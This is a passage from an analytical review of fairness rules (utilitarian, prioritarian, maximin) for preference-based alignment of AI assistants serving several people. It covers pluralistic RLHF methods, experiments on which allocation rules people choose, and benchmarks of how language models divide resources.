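| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
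| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of only two to one was enough to make the reward model no more accurate for the small group than a coin toss, which would give 50%.

Expectation-maximisation sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentages for three pairs of groups, with the large group first.

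| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1 : 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10 : 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

After pooled training at a ratio of ten to one, each small group preferred the original model more often than not. Maximin avoided this without visibly worse results for the large groups. But the maximin model seems to have been trained on data from equal numbers of people in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1 : 1 row. Maximin leads that row by about 1 to 8 points, and a win rate based on 50 requests has a standard error of about 7 points.

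Both models are now far behind current ones, so the win rates are less informative about today's systems. The averaging would persist in a stronger model, because it comes from fitting one reward model to anonymous choices. The experiment didn't include a utilitarian policy trained on the same separate reward models, so it is unclear whether maximin was responsible for the improvement.

### When the worst-off group is small

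Each reward model in this method learns only from its own group's choices. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies a hundredth as many comparisons as another should have about ten times the error. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the small group's share had to reach about 20% before maximin training brought it close to parity.

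One proposed method uses everybody's choices to learn what the groups have in common. It describes each group's reward as a mixture of shared traits, and uses the group's own data only to estimate the mixture. In one test, the large group wanted short film reviews and the small group wanted reviews that were mostly positive but also fairly short. In another, everybody valued correct answers to mathematics problems, but the large group wanted brief working and the small group wanted patient explanations. The table gives the small group's average score.

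| Small group's share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped the very small groups in both tests, but separate reward models did better in mathematics once the small group reached 15%. This may be because sharing pulls a group's estimate towards everybody else's, which is worthwhile only when the group has little data of its own. Maximin training on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics, so even at 20%, errors in the estimated rewards harmed the small group more than the choice between the two methods did.

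Finding out which group is worst off takes data too. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of extra comparisons grows with the inverse fourth power of the relevant gap between groups, so halving the gap multiplies that number by 16. They also argue that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal distribution of answers is most spread out. This can hold only if something fixes the zero of each group's rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is lowest but not how spread out its answers are. Where it does hold, developers should worry that a maximin policy could follow the group that paid the least attention, because careless answers also make a group's preferences look spread out.

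### Whether giving priority requires more data

Zhong and colleagues study the case in which the developer knows which person or group made each comparison. Their method estimates all the parties' rewards together, then judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, so that it doesn't choose a policy just because its rewards were overestimated.

Suppose there are $M$ parties with $n$ comparisons each, $d$ features describe an answer, and $r$ combinations of those features explain how the parties differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's welfare score falls short of the best possible one by no more than a constant times

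$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

The factor $C^*$ is large when the data contain little information about the answers the best policy would give. The same expression applies to the utilitarian rule, the Nash rule (the power family at γ = 1) and the egalitarian rule (maximin). In each case, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

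A developer therefore can't reject maximin on the grounds that its guarantee improves more slowly with more data. The three rules may still differ in difficulty, because each has its own best policy and so its own $C^*$. When parties supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of those numbers, so a single party with few comparisons weakens the guarantee for all three rules.

The Nash rule also requires positive rewards. Zhong and colleagues make the rewards positive by adding the same constant to everyone's, and they acknowledge that the size of the constant can change which policy the rule selects.

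The test of the method used 24 simulated parties in three equal camps. A single reward model fitted to their pooled preferences left a large shortfall, even when every party had the same total weight. The policy trained for the Nash rule also did better than the pooled policy by utilitarian and maximin standards. In this test, keeping the parties' preferences separate seems to have mattered more than the choice of welfare function.

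### Choosing whose preferences to collect

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model guess what each person would prefer. Its guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. In October 2026, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues) proposed a method called WAPA for deciding which guesses to replace with human labels when developers can afford only a few labels.

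WAPA starts by giving each person a utility $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. It estimates the errors by comparing the guesses with those of three other language models. If $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error in the label for person $i$'s comparison $j$, the value of obtaining the true label is roughly proportional to

$$s_{ij}\times w_i\times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

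The first term is the expected gain, the second is a fixed weight for the person, and the third gives more weight to people whose labels are currently poor. The program picks the comparison with the highest value, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that picking labels one at a time this way gives the best allocation of the whole budget under the program's own estimates.

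In the paper's main setting ρ is −5, which corresponds to a priority parameter γ of 6. The paper uses the letter γ for something else, the extra weight on a group that the designer has singled out, and sets it to 2. A priority parameter of 6 has only a modest effect here because the utilities lie close together. In the collection of African profiles, the average before any human labels was 0.82 and the average for the worst-off tenth was 0.77. With 0.5 added to both, a gain for a person in the worst-off tenth counts only about a quarter more than the same gain for an average person. The designer's chosen group gets double weight regardless of how well the labels represent it.

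The next table shows the result for that collection when human labels replace 20% of the guesses. The figures are utilities in per cent.

| Choice of labels | Everyone | Worst-off tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, utilitarian, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, main setting | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

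The worst-off tenth did slightly worse under the main setting than under the utilitarian one, because the double weight shifted labels towards the chosen group. With the double weight but no priority for the worse off, the chosen group received over a third of the labels, though it made up a tenth of the people. Adding priority recovered part of the worst-off tenth's loss, between 1.2 and 1.5 points across the four main collections.

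Ding and colleagues next trained a language model on the mixed labels and tested how well it predicted preferences. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, WAPA recovered 75 to 86% of the average gap between training entirely on AI labels and entirely on true ones, and 72 to 105% of the gap for the worst-off tenth. A leading rival method recovered 50 to 59% of the average gap. In absolute terms, WAPA beat that rival by only 0.30 to 0.52 points, so the whole gap was probably no more than a few points.

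The "human" labels in these tests came from a dataset of synthetic preferences for invented people. In a small additional test, 13 real people ranked answers by how well they suited an invented profile. WAPA's answers had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels and 2.75 for one trained on randomly chosen labels. This is encouraging, but the raters weren't judging how well the answers suited their own preferences.

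### A separate policy for each group

When users don't have to share an outcome, a developer can train several policies instead of one compromise policy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method of this kind, called PREC. It is meant for devices such as powered walking aids, for which one policy per person would be impractical because a regulator would have to check every policy.

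PREC also sorts people by expectation-maximisation, but each person still counts slightly when it fits the reward models of groups they aren't assigned to. This keeps PREC from fitting a model to the mistakes of two or three people when a group is briefly that small. In tests on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users, the change raised the average utility of the worst-off 30% in every test. The largest rise was from 0.364 to 0.481 and the smallest from 0.565 to 0.574.

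With three or five groups, PREC generally did better than both a single shared policy and a separate policy for each user, even when Kim and colleagues corrupted 28% of the labels. Individual policies did badly because each user had labelled only 50 or 100 short clips. The study used the outcome for the worst-off 30% of users only for evaluation, and trained each policy to maximise its own group's reward. The worst-off users gained because the reward models were more accurate, and other users did not have to give anything up.

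Much of what language models learn from preference data is similar. A team assistant can write to A at length and to C in bullet points without making either worse off, but it can't give each of them a separate version of the month's budget.

### How one person can steer a maximin policy

For decisions that do affect everybody, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, showed in August how to turn welfare maximisation into a linear problem. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with a list of weights $\theta_n$ for person $n$. For a choice $z$ between two options, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features and $p_z$ the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is then

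$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(p_z-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

Person $n$'s welfare, compared with deciding everything by tossing a coin, is $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. Welfare depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way, but it depends on the impact in a straight line, and the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. A designer can therefore maximise total welfare and guarantee each person a minimum $b_n$ by solving

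$$\max_\psi\ \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n\cdot\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every } n$$

Setting the same minimum for everyone and raising it as far as possible gives maximin, with total welfare as the tie-breaker. The same solution comes from maximizing a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, both the utilitarian optimum and training on pooled choices left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Guaranteed minimums prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose guarantees were hard to meet.

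An extreme example shows how large the cost can be. Suppose that 999 people prefer one answer and one person prefers the other, and take each person's welfare number to be the probability of getting the answer they prefer. The rules then give the majority its answer with these probabilities:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% |
| γ = 1 | 99.9% |
| γ = 2 | 96.9% |
| γ = 6 | 76.0% |
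| Maximin | 50% |

Maximin would give the same result if 400 people were on the other side instead of one. If the one person has a serious allergy, protecting them may be justified, though the welfare numbers should then reflect what is at stake. If that person clicked at random, 999 people lose half of what they could have had and nobody benefits.

Training on groups instead of individuals reduces this risk, because careless answers partly cancel out within a group. A developer can also ignore groups below a certain size, but that removes protection from some of the people who most need it. A softer rule seems better, either a moderate γ or a guaranteed minimum set below the maximin level. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest one version that limits each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most that person could have gained.

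### Maximin against softer priority

The experiments give little direct evidence on how much priority to use. WAPA's tests are the most direct, because they change only the exponent. With equal weights, moving from the utilitarian rule to γ = 6 raised the label quality of the worst-off tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Ding and colleagues trained models under four welfare settings in two of the collections. Across these settings, each measure of the models' performance on the people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing labels by WAPA instead of at random changed the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

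γ may still matter for an agent despite these small effects. In WAPA, the welfare function determines which labels to buy, but training treats all comparisons alike. The utilities are also much closer together than the team assistant's welfare numbers, so any priority rule makes little difference.

Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Michiel Bakker and others used the power family to train language models to find agreement among people with different preferences. A more direct test would be to train one policy under each value of γ, using the separate reward models from the Tulu2-7B experiment. The test would also need requests on which the groups can't both have what they want.

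### Predicted preference and welfare

Expectation-maximisation finds as many groups as the developer specifies. If there are three groups and only two reward models, the procedure has to merge two of them, and merging the smallest group into another usually reduces the overall fit least. The smallest group's low reward is then averaged with that of the group it joins, so the maximin step can't respond to it.

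People also belong to several groups at once. A colleague may work nights, use a screen reader and be new to the company, but *MaxMin-RLHF* puts each person in only one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) allows groups to overlap if the developer lists them beforehand. It aims to give each group welfare comparable to what the best fixed policy for that group would provide. As with stretched scores, a group whose options are all poor counts as well served once it gets the best of them.

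The maximin step in *MaxMin-RLHF* has a more basic problem. It compares reward levels between groups, but people's choices don't determine those levels. WAPA avoids this by measuring everyone on a common scale, label accuracy, but accurate labels are only a means to good service. A reward model could predict all of A's choices between draft replies while A was still the colleague whose project never got any of the budget.

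## Experiments on which rule people choose for an AI assistant

Some researchers have asked people directly, usually in a simple game with money or points at stake, how they want an assistant to divide its help when it can't satisfy everybody. Data on which draft replies people prefer provide little evidence about this.

### A harvesting game with four unequal fields

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. The group's four fields ranged from sparse to dense and were assigned at random, one to each member. Participants expected a bonus that grew with every tree harvested in their own field, whether by them or by the assistant.

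Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It would either collect as many trees as possible, by working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field was theirs, while the others already knew. Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would protect the worst position, and Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total.

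The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Other players known to be bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled A and B | No significant effect | – |

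If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%. Studies 2 and 3 give a better estimate of the size of the effect because they were much larger and were preregistered.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of what each principle would bring every player, but no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need such a description before they start to reason morally. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may hint at the answer a decent person would give. The study was also small enough to miss a real effect. Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the fifth result in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for general readers, when they write that the pattern emerged in all five variations. An operator who surveys users about an assistant's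 rule should try more than one wording.

### Fairness or caution

After the game, participants drew a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited. When that choice would now lose them the assistant's help, 66% kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field when they first chose. Among participants who had chosen the maximising principle, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the informed group kept it when it would now disadvantage them.

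Part of the gap between 66% and 30% would appear even if the veil hadn't made anyone more committed. The informed participants in this comparison had all chosen to help the disadvantaged while knowing that their own field was sparse. Some of them presumably chose the principle because it benefited them, and would switch once another benefited them more. Nobody behind the veil could choose that way. The extra round was also hypothetical, so sticking to a principle didn't cost anyone real money.

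Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In study 1, whether an explanation mentioned fairness or equality accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. The researchers conclude that fairness matters more than caution. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged had more reason to mention fairness than those who wanted the most trees. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people justify their choices than of what caused them.

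Study 4 makes it harder to accept fairness as the full explanation. Its participants knew that the other players were bots, so no other person could gain from a fair assistant, yet the veil still had an effect. They may have been protecting their own bonus, or acting fairly out of habit even though there was no one to be fair to. The difference matters to a designer whose welfare numbers already reflect people's caution, because choosing a high priority parameter to reflect that caution would count it twice.

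### What the harvesting game leaves out

Participants had only two principles to choose from, so their choices don't show how much priority they wanted to give the worst-off. As the paper describes it, the "prioritarian" principle is maximin, but a participant with a moderate γ might well have picked it too. So might someone who wanted equal help for everybody, or a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such alternatives.

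The stakes were small, with a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50 in the basic version. Computers controlled the other players in every study, but in four of the five the researchers told participants that these players were human. Some participants may have doubted this, since all of them had completed at least 200 earlier online studies. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards and paid everyone the full harvesting bonus.

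The game also uses trees as its measure of welfare. A tree was worth the same bonus to every player, and the assistant knew exactly whose field was sparse. A team assistant has to guess who is worst off, and C may be exaggerating. People who want an assistant to help the disadvantaged might not want it to act on a guess about who they are, and no version of the game tested this.

### Choosing a drink for two guests

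Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people in the United States what a hotel manager should serve two guests who must have the same drink. Participants saw 20 tables of how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. One table contained these numbers:

| Drink | Guests' enjoyment | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 |
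| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 |

Drink 1 has the smallest gap between the guests, drink 2 is the best choice under maximin, drink 3 is the best under the utilitarian rule, and drink 4 gives one guest the most enjoyment. Gates and colleagues estimated which of these four aims best described each participant's choices across all the tables.

Maximin best described the choices of 83% of participants when they acted as the manager, and of between 63% and 83% when a robot manager was to serve the drink. When participants were one of the guests but didn't know which, the share was only 48%, and choices moved towards the larger total. Each version had only about 35 participants, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

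The analysis didn't include a prioritarian rule between the utilitarian one and maximin. In the table above, drink 3 is best under the power family until γ reaches about 1.5, and drink 2 is best from there on. A participant with a γ of 2 would therefore look like a follower of maximin. The numbers were also small and the sacrifices mild. Choosing drink 2 lowers total enjoyment by two points and raises the lowest person's by one. Gates and colleagues expect people to behave differently when the trade-offs are more extreme. Option 3 in the team example is much more extreme, since B and C lose 35 points so that A gains 2.

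The two experiments compared the veil with different alternatives, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the harvesting game, the veil moved choices towards the worst off, but Weidinger and colleagues were comparing it with people who knew what they stood to gain. Gates and colleagues compared it with outsiders who stood to gain nothing, and in their hotel experiment the veil, if anything, moved choices away from the worst off. People may well be most protective of the worst off when they choose for others, less so when they don't know which position they will hold, and least when they know they are well placed. If so, a designer who picks a rule for strangers could give the worst off more priority than the users would choose for themselves.

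Gates and colleagues also had 45 people serve two or three drinks in a row. Maximin fitted their choices best when applied to each guest's total. In the table above, serving drink 2 twice gives the guests 10 and 16, while serving drinks 3 and 4 gives them 16 and 13, so maximin applied to totals favours drinks 3 and 4. People seemed willing to let one guest do badly for a round if the totals were better, as an assistant that plans turns would. The evidence is weaker for three drinks, where the fitted model predicted only 11% of choices, compared with 5% expected by chance.

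### A guaranteed floor

People who can choose from a longer list of principles often prefer something other than maximin. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report experiments in which groups of university students, normally five at a time, discussed how a society should distribute income. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income (maximin), the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In most of the experiments, each student would then receive a random income from a distribution that fitted the principle their group chose.

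Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose an income floor. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income, which is how Frohlich and Oppenheimer define the difference principle. Students in the United States, Canada and Poland made similar choices. Many worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, but they did not want anybody to go hungry. The average floor in North America was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the book's poverty level of $10,000. In Poland it was nearly $20,000.

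The stakes were again low. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents, reports that the original practice rounds paid students $1 for every $10,000 of income.

A floor is easy to apply to the team assistant. If the colleagues agree that nobody should fall below 25, the assistant rules out option 1, which leaves A at 10, and picks option 2 for its larger total. Any floor above 10 and up to 30 gives the same answer, so the colleagues don't need to agree on the exact level. Some participants in the harvesting game may have wanted a floor like this and chosen the prioritarian principle because it was the closest one available.

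### How popular is prioritarianism?

*Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews surveys and laboratory experiments from many countries. The results vary widely. In Muller and Renes's 2017 study of a large and varied German sample, half the participants chose equal shares, 40% chose maximin and 10% tried to maximise total income. Schildberg-Hörisch found maximin preferences in 14% of students at Mannheim.

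Many people also reject the Pigou–Dalton condition, on which prioritarianism rests. Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel whether a society would be better off with one set of incomes than another. When the question used numbers, 47% of answers agreed with the condition, and when it used words, 33% did. A typical question moved one unit from the middle person to the second poorest, turning (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) into (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). Respondents who disliked the change may have felt that it left the poorest person more isolated. If colleagues think this way, the worst-off colleague might resent the assistant for helping the second worst-off catch up with a third, even though the worst-off colleague loses nothing.

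These questions were about income, but the condition is about welfare. A prioritarian can accept that being left behind makes the poorest person worse off, in which case the transfer harms that person in a way the incomes don't show. Support for sharing income doesn't confirm prioritarianism either, since utilitarians can favour it too. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) comes closer to measuring welfare by asking about life satisfaction. It found that 87% of participants would give up some efficiency for equality, whatever their politics. This counts against the utilitarian rule only if participants took each step on the satisfaction scale to be equally large.

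How people divide resources depends partly on why somebody is badly off. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden had people divide earnings between two workers, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing. About 80% of Norwegians and 55% of Americans split the money equally when luck had decided who got it, but only 35% of Norwegians did when productivity had decided. People also give needs more weight than tastes. In a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, which Gates and colleagues discuss, 82% of respondents chose the maximin division of fruit when the recipients needed its vitamins, compared with 28% when the recipients merely liked it.

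The harvesting game assigned sparse fields by lottery, and a disadvantage due to bad luck draws about as much sympathy as any can. Colleagues might feel differently about A if A's requests were hard to complete because A never wrote clear instructions. None of the welfare functions takes that cause into account. The findings on needs do support treating a resident's medication differently from the tidying.

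Both main experiments on assistants used only British or American participants. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), participants in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose 11 times between AI systems with different traits, in a medical, financial or educational setting. Researchers could use the same design but replace the traits with rules for dividing an assistant's time. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies decisions about splitting money, and its participants are paid for guessing the most common answer. That method measures what people think others would accept, which an operator may need to know before launching an assistant that sometimes puts a user last.

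### Whether popular choice can justify a rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that a principle gains ethical weight when people agree on it under impartial conditions. They checked whether something else could explain the agreement. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to risk, but the members' views on the principles predicted what their groups chose, and these differences didn't. This makes it less likely that the result reflects one country's politics, though students in all three countries could still share a mistake.

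Another difficulty is that impartial people disagree. Neither an outside observer nor a person behind the veil of ignorance has a reason to favour themselves, yet Schokkaert and Tarroux report that the two choose differently in a wide range of settings. Somebody has to decide which kind of impartiality counts, and they can't do that by collecting more survey data.

Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence like theirs "cannot conclusively settle" which principles an AI system should follow. Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questions whether health care surveys support the argument against prioritarianism that Otsuka and Voorhoeve base on them. Schokkaert and Tarroux also deny that a majority makes a view right, but they think philosophers should use common opinion as a serious check, because the intuitions of well-paid professors may be biased too. That seems reasonable.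 A prioritarian who learns that half of respondents reject Pigou–Dalton should find out why, and may conclude that the respondents were answering a different question.

When an agent serves only a few people, they can agree on its rule themselves. A rule that all three colleagues accepted in advance would have A's consent, which the choices of 2,508 strangers in a survey can't provide. Unanimity may be easier to reach than it sounds. All 76 of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups that needed it and had no time limit achieved it, though they had only a few dollars at stake and no manager in the room. The seven groups that failed had been told to vote after five minutes, so the end of a long meeting is probably a bad time to seek agreement.

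## Tests of language models that serve or allocate among several people

Colleagues who agree on a rule can write it into their assistant's instructions. If they don't, the language model still has to choose whom to help, and researchers have begun to measure what models do in such cases. The results need careful reading because a model that says the worst-off user should come first may miscalculate which option helps that user most, or may calculate correctly but act differently in the middle of a long task.

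### Finding a fair division and recognising one

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2024 with people who had answered the same questions in a 2007 study. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of ten problems listed how much a few people valued several items and asked for the fairest division. Each model answered every problem 100 times. One problem used these values, along with 5 units of money worth a point each to whoever received them:

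| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets item 1, the second gets item 2 and the money, and the third gets item 3, each ends up with 45. This is the maximin division, and 55.1% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. Under the utilitarian rule, the third person would get items 1 and 3, which would raise the total from 135 to 140 but leave the first person with at most the 5 units of money.

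The next table shows the three most common kinds of answer across all ten problems. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Each percentage counts answers with exactly the properties named, except that a division with the largest total is always efficient as well.

| | Most common | Second | Third |
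|---|---|---|---|
| People | Equal welfare, 12.4% | Envy-free, 9.9% | Envy-free, maximin and efficient, 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | Efficient, 20.4% | Largest total, 11.2% | Envy-free, maximin and efficient, 9.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Efficient, 14.9% | Envy-free and efficient, 14.8% | Envy-free, 12.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Largest total, 30.8% | Efficient, 26.0% | Envy-free and maximin, 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Envy-free, 19.0% | Efficient, 16.8% | Largest total, 11.6% |

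The models often proposed maximin divisions that were also envy-free, but when no division was both, they tended to choose envy-free divisions over maximin ones.

These answers are poor evidence of the models' moral views. The models' explanations show that they often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which can produce a large total or an envy-free division but rarely an equal one. They also compared numbers wrongly and misapplied definitions. When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a short menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Both could therefore recognise an equal division, though they seldom found one themselves. Gemini and Llama hardly ever picked the equal division from the menu, so better arithmetic alone would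 not have changed their answers.

Telling GPT-4o and Claude to care about the worst-off person helped, but they still produced a maximin division in fewer than half of their answers. Changing the order of the people or the items also affected the answers. Arithmetic errors have probably become rarer since 2024, but an operator who wants maximin can avoid them altogether by having ordinary software calculate which option the rule selects. The model would then only have to list the options and estimate the welfare numbers, though this is still hard.

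A newer test gives little reason to expect stronger models to agree with people more. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and asked whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap with another pirate. They compared its answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases. The models in the main comparison matched individual people's answers 55 to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, matched 61% of answers, while Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, matched 67%. No model could have reached 100%, because people disagreed with one another.

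The models were far more willing than people to accept swaps that left both sides better off, but unlike some people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off. If each user has a separate agent and those agents never concede anything, an arbiter will have to protect whoever is worst off.

### A mayor who hands out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests allocation over a long series of decisions. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns one task at a time, either a mathematics problem or a research question, to one of 12 members. Whoever gets the task earns a commission whether or not they solve it. If they fail, the mayor can reassign it. Each of the 63 sequences has 50 tasks and takes about 100 rounds. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same members do well throughout a sequence,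 which keeps efficiency and equality in conflict.

If member $j$ has received $x_j$ tasks and there are $n$ members with an average of $\bar{x}$, the benchmark measures inequality by the Gini coefficient:

$$G=\frac{\sum_j\sum_k |x_j-x_k|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

It is 0 when everyone has received the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one member has received them all. Efficiency, $R$, is the number of solved tasks divided by the cost of the computing that the members used. The overall score is

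$$(1-G)\times R$$

The table shows some of the 20 models, along with three fixed rules that involve no language model. The scores differ slightly from the products of the other two columns, presumably because each score is an average over the 63 sequences.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − G) | Efficiency (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
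| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Most efficient members | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored highest of the 20 models and GPT-5 scored lowest, although GPT-5 ranked far higher on a popular leaderboard of conversational ability. Fifteen of the models scored below random choice. Every model scored below a rule that gives each task to the member with the fewest tasks so far and breaks ties in favor of the more efficient member. This rule is maximin applied to running totals, and a programmer could write it in a few lines.

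The comparison with the fixed rules casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models are strongly utilitarian. A mayor who cared only about efficiency could have reached 122, but no model got above 70. The models sacrificed equality without gaining much efficiency, which seems partly due to relying too heavily on the members' initial test scores. The correlation between those scores and the number of tasks a member received was 0.80 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. Efficiency here also means the town's output, not the members' welfare. Each round pays one commission regardless of who gets it, so a utilitarian who counted only commissions would have no reason to favour the more able members.

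This benchmark rewards equality, which is not the same as giving priority to the worst off. Suppose three members have received 2, 6 and 7 tasks under one mayor and 3, 3 and 9 under another. The first distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.22 and the second 0.27, so the first mayor scores higher if efficiency is equal. Maximin favours the second distribution because its worst-off member has 3 tasks instead of 2.

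The mayor's instructions are to allocate work fairly and efficiently, and each round's feedback includes both $G$ and $R$. The models still failed to act on this aim over many rounds, and distributed work less equally than chance would have.

Small changes to the instructions shifted the results. Shi and colleagues promised ten of the models a reward for equal distributions, or threatened them with a penalty for unequal ones. Each raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to accepted standards or to the value of fairness raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. Limiting the mayor's answers to one sentence reduced equality in eight of nine models. The researchers describe this as becoming more utilitarian with less thought, but their figures show that efficiency also fell in four of the nine, which suggests that some models were allocating worse. An operator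 can evidently push a model towards equality with a sentence, but it is less clear that the effect would survive a message from C pushing the other way.

### When authority outranks need

The members of the simulated town never ask for anything. In Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in April 2026 and have since extended to 26 models, several users make requests that may conflict. Its formal model has the agent choose the action $a$ that solves

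$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a;\,C_i,\,p_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in\mathcal{F}$$

Here $U_i$ is user $i$'s utility, which can depend on private information $C_i$ and on the user's authority $p_i$. The weight $w_i$ is set externally, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the organisation's rules allow. The benchmark tests three special cases. In the first, users give conflicting instructions and the one with more authority prevails. In the second, the agent may reveal confidential data only to people on a list. In the third, it schedules a meeting for a time when every required person can attend.

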